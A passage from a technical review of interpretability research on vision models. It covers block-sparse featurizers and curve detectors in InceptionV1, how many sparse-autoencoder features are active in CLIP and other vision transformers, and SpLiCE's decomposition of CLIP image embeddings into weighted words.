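Fel and colleagues built their block-sparse featurizers to keep such a continuum together. The code $z$ is divided into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each. In the version they used for curves, the *Grassmannian* featurizer, each block has a matrix $D_g$ whose $b$ columns are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The encoder measures how far the activation $x$ extends along these directions:

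$$z_g = \gamma\, D_g^{\top}x$$

Here $\gamma$ is a single learned scale shared by all the blocks. The featurizer then ranks the blocks by their norm, $\|z_g\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of a block's numbers. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the activation from what is left:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \,\in\, \text{top } k} D_g\, z_g$$

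Suppose there are four blocks of two numbers each, and $k$ is 2:

| Block | Values | Norm | Values after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, −4) | 5.00 | (3, −4) |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| D | (−2, 0) | 2.00 | (−2, 0) |

The two values in block B pass through unchanged, and neither has to be positive or small. They carry no penalty, so training does not push an active block towards using only one of its directions. The norm measures how strongly the block's feature is present, and the values give the activation's position on the feature's shape.

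Ranking by norm also makes the choice of axes inside a block irrelevant, because rotating the axes of a two-number block changes both numbers but not the norm. A block needs negative values to represent a full circle centred on zero. ReLU would leave only a quarter of that circle intact in a two-number block.

The *vanilla* featurizer also keeps the top $k$ blocks, but it learns its encoder and decoder separately and does not require right angles. The *group lasso* featurizer subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm and removes blocks whose norm is below the threshold, so the number of blocks it keeps can vary. With a threshold of 1.5, block B in the example would shrink to (2.1, −2.8), block D to (−0.5, 0), and the other two to zero.

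### A test with known factors

Nobody knows the true factors behind a real network's activations, so Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, disks and helices. A circle needs two dimensions and a sphere three, so together the factors needed nearly twice as many dimensions as the space had. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen factors.

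For each factor, the team found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence, then measured how well that block alone reconstructed the factor's contribution. They compared the result with that of an ordinary top-k sparse autoencoder, which is the vanilla featurizer with blocks of one number. To make the test fair, they let the autoencoder use as many of its best-fitting entries as the factor had dimensions, for example two for a circle.

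| Method | Average R² per factor |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active factors' subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | about 0.53 |

The score measures whether a factor can be found in one place, not how well a method reproduces the whole activation. An autoencoder that spread a circle over ten entries could reproduce the circle well and still score badly, because the test would use only two of those entries.

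The team also tried two recent methods that use multidimensional units but do not follow the block-sparse rule. One, MFA, scored 0.38. It models each activation as coming from a single factor, so it cannot represent a sum of four. When the team added MFA's learned subspaces instead, the score rose to about 0.88. This suggests that treating an activation as a sum matters as much as giving each concept several dimensions.

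The team generated the data without noise and from the same additive model that the block methods assume, which favours those methods. The team also reported each method at its best settings. The result shows that block-sparse featurizers can separate such factors when they exist, but it does not show whether a vision model's activations contain them. Curves offer a partial check, because earlier work had already mapped the orientations involved.

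### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, trained a Grassmannian featurizer on InceptionV1. One of the featurizer's blocks stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family of curves as a single connected loop, whereas individual neurons and autoencoder entries each covered a narrow range of orientations.

The team had given the block 16 numbers, far more than a circle needs, and examined how it used them. They turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution to the activation, $m(\theta)$, at each angle $\theta$. The contribution returns to its starting point after a full turn. Any smooth loop of this kind can be written as an average plus a sum of simpler loops, called *Fourier modes*:

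$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \big(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

The vectors $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ set the plane and size of each loop, and mode $\omega$ goes round its loop $\omega$ times while the curve turns once. Take a smile-shaped curve as the starting point and turn it anticlockwise. The pair $(\cos \omega\theta, \sin \omega\theta)$ then takes these values:

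| Curve | Angle | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Closing bracket, ")" | 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Frown | 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Opening bracket, "(" | 270° | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Mode 1 gives each of the four curves a different value. Mode 2 gives the smile and the frown one value and the two brackets another, so it distinguishes curves by their axis but not by which way they face. Mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees. In the curve block, these three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

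Two numbers are enough to specify an angle, but they allow only broadly tuned detectors. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of the two numbers in mode 1 responds at half its peak to a curve 60 degrees away from its best orientation. If it adds equal amounts of modes 2 and 3, its response falls to half at about 29 degrees. The higher modes can therefore support the narrow tuning that Cammarata's team found.

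The modes may also explain why curve neurons in the layers before 3b respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their best orientation. Cammarata and colleagues found these responses and called them "echoes". A neuron that read only mode 2 would respond equally to smiles and frowns, and one that read a mixture of modes could have a weaker second response. Fel's team likewise suggests that neurons whose responses repeat after 180 degrees read from mode 2.

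Fourier modes can describe any loop, including one distorted by noise, so finding several of them proves little by itself. To test whether noise could explain the higher modes, Fel and colleagues kept mode 1 of the block's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy. Modes 2 and 3 then each carried only 0.04% of the variance, compared with 26% and 17% in the network's raw response to the curves, before the featurizer processed it. The higher modes therefore come from the network. The fourth mode still carries 7%, however, so there is no sharp cutoff after the third.

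Fel's team concludes that the multiplicity of curve features is an artifact of the sparse autoencoder, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder's entries, whose number depends on the dictionary. It is less convincing for the neurons, which are part of the network and are tuned to separate orientations regardless of the dictionary. A ring of evenly spaced, narrowly tuned neurons would itself produce a loop with several Fourier modes, so the same activity can be described both as a single block, which captures what the group represents, and as ten neurons, which divide the orientations among them.

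### How one quantity becomes many features

Reproducing a loop like this accurately takes six numbers, two for each of its three Fourier modes, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary entries are single directions, would generally need about six active entries whenever a curve appeared. A tight sparsity limit therefore favours tiling the loop with many narrow entries, each approximating one stretch of it. Fel and colleagues argue that this is the predictable result of applying a penalty meant for single directions to a factor with several dimensions.

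Bhalla and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fel's, distinguish two forms of tiling. In *shattering*, hardly any entries are active together. In *dilution*, many overlapping entries are active at once, but no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial data, they found that top-k autoencoders came closest to keeping each shape together when about four entries were active, and did worse with fewer or more.

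They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and looked at continuous concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. The share of a concept's variation that the autoencoders reproduced kept rising as the team added entries and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied, which is dilution. For years, most of the autoencoders had some entries that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. This evidence comes from text, so the curve detectors remain the more direct evidence for vision.

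Splitting a perceptual quantity among many features can make it look like a collection of rare concepts. In an invented example, 18% of image positions contain a curve, and all orientations are equally common. If a dictionary has 36 entries that each cover ten degrees, each entry is active at 0.5% of positions and looks highly selective. A single block for all curves is active at 18%, which would make it dense under the 10% cutoff that Sun and colleagues used for language models. Sorting features by frequency would therefore classify the same information as sparse or dense depending on how the dictionary divides it.

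Counting over whole images can inflate the number further. A bicycle wheel contains curves of every orientation, so all 36 entries would be active somewhere on it, whereas a block-sparse code would have one active block. But that block's 16 values must be stored at every position where it is active, so a fair comparison counts the values as well as the blocks.

The fragments also cause practical problems for interpretability. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different training runs seem to find different features partly because a continuous shape can be cut up in many equally good ways. They also argue that strengthening one fragment pushes the activation off the shape instead of along it, which would explain why controlling a model through single features is often unreliable.

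Researchers can try to reassemble the fragments after training, but comparing the entries' directions can miss connections, because entries that cover neighbouring stretches of a shape need not point in similar directions. Bhalla's team looked at which entries are active together, using the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that separates direct links between entries from their overall frequency. Entries that jointly span a shape have positive links, and entries that divide it up have negative links because they exclude one another. For colours, days and temperatures in Llama, these links grouped the entries correctly, while similarity of direction did not. The team calls this a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

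### Can people recognise the patterns?

Dictionaries of single directions can be easier to interpret than neurons, even if they split up continuous quantities. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, with three experiments on two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully.

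Each participant saw photographs for only neurons or only dictionary directions. On every trial, a panel on the right showed nine photographs that strongly activated one unit, and a panel on the left showed nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new photographs shared the visual pattern of those on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time. The choice should be harder when a unit responds to unrelated things.

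The team tested 80 neurons from each network, spread over many layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. To learn the directions, they used non-negative matrix factorization (a form of dictionary learning in which neither the directions nor their weights can be negative) rather than a sparse autoencoder.

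In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer from the subject matter alone, for example by noticing that one of the two new photographs showed a monkey and the panel on the right did not. Later experiments reduced this problem by matching the kinds of object in the two panels.

| Network and experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, panels not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
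| ResNet50, panels matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, panels matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary directions did better every time, by four to nine percentage points. Colin and colleagues also checked that the directions mattered at least as much as the neurons to the networks' decisions, so the gain did not come from choosing clear but irrelevant patterns. They caution that the matching only partly removed the shortcut of relying on subject matter.

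The task measures whether a unit's images share a recognisable pattern, not whether the unit represents a whole feature. Nine photographs of curves facing the same way would make an easy trial even if the unit were one of 36 fragments of a single quantity. High accuracy therefore can't rule out the fragmentation that Bhalla's team describes.

ResNet50 and VGG16 did about equally well when participants saw neurons, but ResNet50 did better when they saw dictionary directions. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, which the team takes as a sign of greater superposition.

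Accuracy for dictionary directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionaries help more in later layers, though the evidence is weaker in VGG16, where the two correlations are closer. One possible reason is that some early neurons, like the curve detectors, already respond to a single simple pattern and leave less for a dictionary to separate. Another is that people recognise an object part across nine photographs more easily than a texture or an edge, even when a unit responds cleanly to the texture or edge.

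## CLIP's image patches: hundreds of active features in every layer

A feature can be easy to recognise whether ten features are active at once or a thousand, so recognition experiments can't show how sparse a code is. Researchers have counted the active features in each layer of CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, and found hundreds in every layer for image patches. OpenAI trained CLIP's image network and text network together on 400 million captioned images, so that the vector for an image would lie close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions. This training might be expected to produce a sparse code made up mainly of concepts, because captions mostly name things and rarely mention details such as the brightness of a wall.

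Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Prisma*. Prisma is an open-source toolkit that comes with more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders and related networks, many of them for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. This model has twelve layers. It cuts an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and adds a summary token. Most of the autoencoders reconstruct the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, and each autoencoder's dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 times as many.

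Joseph and colleagues report that a CLIP patch activates 500 or more autoencoder features, while a token in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, activates between 12 and 74. Their heading for this result calls vision sparsity "higher", but they mean that L0, the number of active features, is higher, so the code is denser. They describe the reconstruction fidelity as comparable but give no figure for GPT-2.

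### The count depends on the autoencoder

Joseph's team trained several sets of autoencoders on the same network, some on all tokens and others on only patches or only summary tokens. The table gives the average number of active features in four of the twelve layers, numbered from 0, with the share of variance explained in brackets.

| Autoencoders | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
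| All tokens, L1 penalty | 1,111 (98.6%) | 2,068 (98.0%) | 1,571 (98.2%) | 1,405 (98.4%) |
| The same, summary token only | 40 | 157 | 791 | 1,189 |
| Trained on patches, L1 penalty | 989 (99%) | 965 (99%) | 965 (99%) | 829 (99%) |
| Trained on summary tokens, L1 penalty | 935 (82%) | 681 (95%) | 623 (76%) | 386 (65%) |
| Trained on summary tokens, top-k rule | 64 (90%) | 64 (94%) | 64 (87%) | 64 (84%) |

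In the set trained on all tokens, the average number of active features nearly doubles between layers 0 and 4, then falls but stays above its layer 0 value, so depth alone doesn't make the code sparser. The summary token's count rises almost thirtyfold. This token begins as the same vector for every image, so there is little to describe until later layers have gathered information from the patches. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, where the summary token had hardly any active features in the early layers.

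The number of active features for patches is roughly flat across layers. In the autoencoders trained only on summary tokens, the number falls with depth instead of rising as it does in the first set, though fidelity also falls.

Unequal penalties are part of the reason. For all tokens, Joseph and colleagues used the same penalty in the residual stream of every layer except layer 2, where it was five times stronger. That layer has only 718 active features and an explained variance of 91%. For patches, the penalty constant $\lambda$ ranges from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. Most of these values are so small that the counts probably reflect how many features stay active with almost no penalty. The same constant can also affect two layers differently. If activations are twice as large in one layer as in the other, the squared error is four times as large but the penalty term only twice as large.

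The number of active features also differs between autoencoders trained on the same layer. At layer 4, the autoencoder trained on all tokens activates more than twice as many features as the one trained only on patches, even though patches make up 49 of every 50 tokens and the patch-only autoencoder is slightly more faithful.

Many of these counts also exceed 768, the number of dimensions in the activation. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of dictionary entries with positive weights can be rewritten using at most 768 of them. In two dimensions, for example, 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) equals (3, 2), but so does (1, 0) + 2(1, 1), which uses only two entries. The 2,068 features at layer 4 are therefore less compact than the activation they describe, and for any given token, well over half of them could be dropped if the others were reweighted.

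### What 89 features preserve

The patch autoencoder for layer 10 had a penalty more than 300 times stronger than that of any other layer in the set. It kept 72% of the variance with an average of 89 active features, while the autoencoders for the other eleven layers kept 99% with between about 760 and 1,010. If layer 10 resembles its neighbours, keeping the last quarter or so of the variance takes more than 700 additional features.

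That remaining variance could contain fine perceptual detail, but it could also be noise. To find out how much of it CLIP needs, Joseph and colleagues ran the network on reconstructions in place of the real activations and measured how well it labelled ImageNet photographs. They used the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct one of 1,000 labels. As a worst case, they replaced the activations with zeros. The share of the loss gap that the reconstruction recovers is then

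$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}} = \frac{6.9082 - 6.7638}{6.9082 - 6.7621} \approx 0.99$$

for layer 10. The reported figure is 98.9%, which suggests that the 89 features preserve almost everything CLIP uses.

This result is weaker than it looks because the losses of the intact and zeroed models differ by only about 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The zeroed model is at chance, since $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$. The intact model appears barely better, even though CLIP is a capable classifier, probably because a scale factor is missing. CLIP multiplies the similarity between the image and each label by about 100 before converting the results to probabilities. If the similarity is 0.15 higher for the correct label than for each of the other 999, the correct label gets a probability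 of 99.97% with the factor of 100, but 0.12% without it. The second figure gives a loss close to the reported 6.762. A loss on this scale mainly reflects the average margin between the correct label and the rest, so it can't show whether the model can still distinguish two breeds of dog.

The test for patches may also overstate the quality of the reconstruction, because the worst case seems to erase every token while the autoencoder replaces only the patches. CLIP takes its output from the summary token, so erasing only the patches after layer 11, the last layer, could not affect the loss. Yet the loss listed for the zeroed model at that layer is at chance, while the patch reconstruction scores 100%. At layer 10, only one layer remains in which the patches can affect the summary token.

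Joseph's team ran a firmer test on DINO, an earlier model from Meta that learned from images without captions. Its loss is 1.89 when intact and about 7.1 when zeroed. At layer 8, an average of 530 features per token kept 90% of the variance and recovered 98% of this much larger gap. The other layers averaged between 507 and 1,105 features and kept 95% to 99% of the variance. High counts therefore also occur in a model trained without captions.

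With 64 active features for the summary token at layer 11, CLIP's loss was lower than with the original activation by less than 0.005 nats, even though the reconstruction omitted 16% of the variance. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes noise. At least, the omitted variation was not needed for naming the picture, though it might be needed for describing how the picture looks. However, the improvement is small, and small gaps can produce odd scores. For one part of layer 11, the reconstruction recovers 136% of a gap of 0.006 nats.

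### Do images need more features than text?

Joseph and colleagues leave open why CLIP differs from GPT-2 but offer four possible explanations: images contain more information than text, patches cover more of the input than text tokens do, summary tokens differ from patches, and training methods designed for language may work poorly for vision.

The inputs support the idea that images contain more information than text. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, whereas a GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 options and takes fewer than 16 bits to specify. But an autoencoder describes activations rather than pixels, and a token's activation also carries context from earlier words.

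A count that needs no dictionary points the other way. Every layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, and if these neurons use ReLU, many of their outputs are exactly zero. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained such networks from scratch and counted the non-zero neurons on test data:

| Network | Training data | Non-zero neurons |
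|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 8.7% |
| ViT-B | Captioned images, with CLIP's loss | 9.2% |
| ViT-L, a larger model | Photographs of places | 3.9% |
| T5-Base, a language model | Web text | 29.9% |

By this measure, the vision models are sparser. The comparison is limited because T5-Base is a different kind of model from GPT-2 and Peng's team trained it for only 100,000 steps. CLIP also uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so its neurons are rarely exactly zero, and counting neurons is not the same as counting features. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that images require denser activity than text. When Peng's team changed the activation function and other training details, the share fell to 5.5% in the ViT-B trained on ImageNet and to 18% in T5. Accuracy on images dropped by only about half a percentage point and the loss on text improved, so the type of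 data can't be the only influence on raw sparsity.

Autoencoders can also produce low counts for image tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which passes the output of a CLIP encoder to a language model. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 entries on a mixture of image and text tokens inside the language model, and on average only five features were active. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions barely reduced accuracy on questions about pictures. This would be a stronger counterexample if the language model relied on image tokens in all its layers. Erasing them after layer 12, however, had a negligible effect on the coherence of its descriptions, and three of the five autoencoders were in deeper layers, where even a poor reconstruction would do little harm.

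The effect of patch size is harder to assess. CLIP processes about 50 tokens for an image, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at once, roughly 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues therefore divide 500 features by 20 to get 25 per patch, which is within GPT-2's range. In effect, they compare the total for an image, about 25,000 active features, with the total for a full GPT-2 input, 12,000 to 76,000. But 1,024 tokens is GPT-2's maximum, and a 50-token paragraph would total only 600 to 3,700. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with different patch sizes and see whether smaller patches need fewer features.

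Even that test might be hard to interpret, because a CLIP patch also describes other parts of the picture. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a linear map from patch vectors into the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose autoencoder features already had text labels. They looked for strongly active features that named an object in the picture, such as "cat", and checked whether the patch with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. It did for 93% of these features with DINOv2's patches but only 20% with CLIP's. CLIP did somewhat better with larger language models, so the score partly depends on the receiving model. But if many CLIP patches contain information about the whole picture, cutting the picture into smaller patches would not necessarily reduce the number of features in each.

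The difference between patches and the summary token helps explain why the trends with depth disagree. It can't explain the gap with language, because patches alone have more than 750 active features in eleven of the twelve layers. The most extreme figure that Joseph and colleagues cite comes from a summary token in the image encoder of the picture generator Kandinsky, where another researcher's autoencoder activated 122,631 features. Joseph's team divides this among the patches to get 479 each, then adjusts for GPT-2's longer input to get 120. But a summary token is a single vector, and vectors in models of this kind have at most a few thousand numbers, so by Carathéodory's theorem, at most a few thousand of those features would be enough to reconstruct it.

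The best-supported explanation for the high feature count is the autoencoders' training method. For the summary token, autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty used about 5 to 15 times as many features as those trained with a top-k rule, but their explained variance was at most one percentage point higher in any layer. At layer 11, the L1 autoencoder explained 65% of the variance with 386 features, while the top-k autoencoder explained 84% with 64. A large part of the original count therefore came from the autoencoder.

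The evidence is less clear for patches. Joseph and colleagues also trained top-k autoencoders on them, with 64 or 128 active features. Some features responded to several unrelated things, which the team takes as a sign that patches may need more active features. Splitting continuous quantities across many features, as InceptionV1 does with curves, could also raise the number. Nobody has yet compared CLIP with GPT-2 using the same type of autoencoder at the same measured fidelity, so we don't know how much of the gap between them would remain.

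### More concepts in deeper layers, but no fewer features

A later study made a more even comparison between layers. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained top-k autoencoders on every layer of three models: a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, DINOv2, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They rescaled the activations and made 50 passes through the training images, while Joseph's team made one. They then fitted a formula for the reconstruction error in each layer:

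$$L(f,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

Here $f$ is the number of entries in the dictionary, $k$ is the number active at once, and the Greek letters are constants that differ between layers. The last term doesn't contain $f$, so it is error that a wider dictionary cannot remove. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in every layer. The team used it to work out which combinations of $f$ and $k$ leave 15% of the activation unexplained.

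Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary to reach this standard, but the last two layers needed fewer, possibly because they are close to the output. The top-k results for CLIP's summary token are partly consistent with this, since fidelity with 64 features falls from 96% in the early layers to about 85% in the last few.

What the features represent changes considerably over the same layers. The team labelled 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in all. Early features mostly responded to colours, lines and other patterns within a patch. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when they fitted inside a single patch. Later features more often responded to objects and their parts, such as the foreheads of various animals. If concepts replaced perceptual features, and concepts are sparser, deeper layers should have fewer active features.

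The model may add concepts to the perceptual features without displacing them, which would reconcile these findings. The residual stream is a running total, so what an early layer writes can persist unless a later layer cancels it. For example, in early layers of the transformer trained on labels, some position features were active only in a particular row, column or patch. In deeper layers the patterns were more diffuse, but together the position features still covered the whole image.

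In the middle layers, the features often formed two groups, one active on many tokens and the other only occasionally. We would expect this pattern if the code combined widespread perceptual features with selective concepts. But frequency alone doesn't show that the first group is perceptual, because some concepts are common too.

### Comparing the features with random ones

These counts are less informative if the features are arbitrary, which good reconstruction doesn't rule out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k type recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%,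 and almost all of those were among the most common.

They then trained autoencoders on language models while keeping the dictionary directions close to their random starting values. A second language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the restricted autoencoders and 90% for ordinary ones, so a feature that people can describe is not necessarily one that the network uses.

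Korznikov and colleagues compared Joseph's CLIP autoencoders from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with copies that had random weights. They looked at images that activated each feature at several strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the features by eye, without a score, so the comparison doesn't show how often training helped.

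The comparison also covered only features active less than 0.1% of the time. Even if all 49,152 features were that rare, fewer than 50 would be active on average. The autoencoders trained on all tokens average more than 1,500 active features in those four layers, so at least 96% of their activity must come from more frequent features, which the comparison left out.

Olson and colleagues found a sharper difference in DINOv2 using WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories. For each feature, they found the smallest category that included every ImageNet class on which the feature was active, then measured how much of that category the feature covered. Of 491,520 features from all layers, 479 covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. In one late layer, such features matched groups like whales, warships and woodwind instruments.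 But random vectors are easier to beat than partly trained autoencoders, and 479 is only about 0.1% of the features. The test also measures only how well features match categories of objects, so a feature that tracked brightness perfectly would fail it.

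## CLIP's image embedding: a picture as a short list of words

After its last layer, CLIP turns the summary token into a single vector, the image's *embedding*, which people use to classify and search for images. In the ViT-B/32 version, the embedding has 512 numbers. Each patch activates hundreds of autoencoder features inside the network, but the embedding seems to allow a much shorter description. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) approximated it with a weighted sum of only 5 to 20 words and short phrases.

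### Writing a vector in words

SpLiCE works because CLIP's text network turns any phrase into a vector of the same length as an image's. Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. They filtered out explicit material, near-synonyms, and two-word phrases whose vector was almost the average of the two words' vectors. They then kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words and the 5,000 most frequent remaining two-word phrases. These 15,000 text vectors form a dictionary in which every entry has a name from the start.

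Image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the space. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random photographs have an average similarity of about 0.3, and so do two random captions, but a random photograph and a random caption have a similarity near 0. Image vectors therefore share a large component that no positive sum of word vectors can supply. To remove it, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average vocabulary vector from each phrase vector, then rescale everything to length one. When they decomposed the average image vector itself, they got words like "flickr" and "posed", so the subtraction seems to remove little beyond the fact that the input is a photograph.

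With $z$ for the centred image vector and $C$ for the matrix of centred phrase vectors, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w \,\geq\, 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

This is the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary is fixed and there is no encoder. A solver searches for the best weights for each image, as Olshausen and Field did for patches of photographs.

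The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions, which would give a similarity of −1. After centring, the average similarity was 0.14 for 71 pairs of antonyms and 0.61 for a word and the same word preceded by "not".

One result from the paper concerns the curly-coated retriever, a black dog with tight curls. Its name has too many words for the vocabulary. When Bhalla and colleagues combined the lists for ImageNet's photographs of the breed, the main entries included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The similarities below are invented, and the phrases are treated as if they were at right angles to one another. In that case, each weight is simply the similarity minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.25$:

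| Phrase | Similarity to the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| retriever dog | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| black dog | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| grass | 0.20 | 0 |

The list leaves out the grass in the picture. The penalty shrinks every weight, so the weighted sum has a length of only 0.27, and SpLiCE rescales it to length one. Its similarity to the image vector is then 0.69. The three phrases describe the dog well but leave more than half of the image vector's squared length unexplained.

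### Accuracy survives better than similarity

Real decompositions behave in much the same way. Bhalla and colleagues tested them with *zero-shot classification*, in which CLIP compares the image vector with the text vectors for "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the most similar. They replaced the image vector with its reconstruction from 20 to 35 words:

| Image collection | Original vector | 20 to 35 words |
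|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

Similarity to the original vector was much worse, often no better than with a dictionary of 15,000 random directions. Random directions can still match a vector fairly well, though. A rough calculation suggests that adding up the 20 best matches from that dictionary in 512 dimensions gives a similarity of about 0.55. But the random dictionary did far worse at classification, so words preserve information useful for classification that an equally close copy can lose.

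Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning of the image and miss "non-semantic" content, such as lighting and camera angle. The classification test can't establish the second claim, because it measures only how well the image vector lines up with the text vectors for the class names. STL10 has ten classes, so its scores depend on at most ten of the 512 dimensions, and changes in the other 502 wouldn't affect the answers. The test shows that the list keeps what is needed to name the picture, but the list could be dropping appearance, less prominent objects, or noise.

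Some of the shortfall may come from assuming that CLIP's vector for a combined input is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by pasting two ImageNet photographs onto a blank canvas and finding the weighted sum of the photographs' separate vectors that came closest to the canvas's vector. The best weights were close to one half each, but the similarity was only 0.76, so even a sum of the correct two vectors left about 42% of the squared length unexplained. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the similarity was 0.88, which leaves about 23% unexplained.

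The lists also include some words for appearance. A close-up got the phrase "macro shot", and a monochrome photograph got "blackandwhite bw". In a collection of car photographs, the weight on "yellow" roughly followed the share of yellow cars in each model year. People mention these properties because most pictures lack them. A photograph taken in ordinary light has an equally definite brightness, but its list is unlikely to include a word for it.

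### What a fixed vocabulary can hide

The solver can describe an image only with entries in its vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are animals with longer names, such as the red-breasted merganser, and zero-shot accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. When no entry fits, the solver uses the nearest ones, which can be misleading. For example, "doll" was among the top seven entries for ImageNet's photographs of kimonos, all of which show real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its training captions, but a gap in the vocabulary could have contributed.

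Nouns make up most of the lists, partly because a noun can imply an adjective. Bhalla and colleagues point out that "lemon" is a shorter way to write "yellow" and "fruit". An embedding may therefore represent the colour even if "yellow" isn't on its list.

Other content rarely appears in captions. *From What to How* (2025) describes components of a larger CLIP model that respond strongly but match no ImageNet-21k label well, including components for watermarks, car logos and captions printed inside the image. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two images in the representations of models like CLIP also depends on the camera model and on JPEG compression. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) argues that earlier decompositions also miss variation *within*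 a concept. A weight on "dog" measures how strongly the image matches the word, but not what that particular dog looks like.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much is lost when features are put into words. A language model was given two photographs and asked which one activated a particular autoencoder feature more strongly, using either a written description of the feature or example images that activated it strongly. For features from SigLIP 2, another model trained on captioned images, the language model was right on photographs of cars 61.4% of the time with descriptions and 65.5% with examples. On ImageNet the figures were 71.1% and 71.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Descriptions were thus nearly as good as example images for everyday categories but worse for fine distinctions. The test used patch features and left out any that were active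 on more than 0.1% of images, so it doesn't show how well words describe features for widespread perceptual quantities.

### Dictionaries learned from the embeddings

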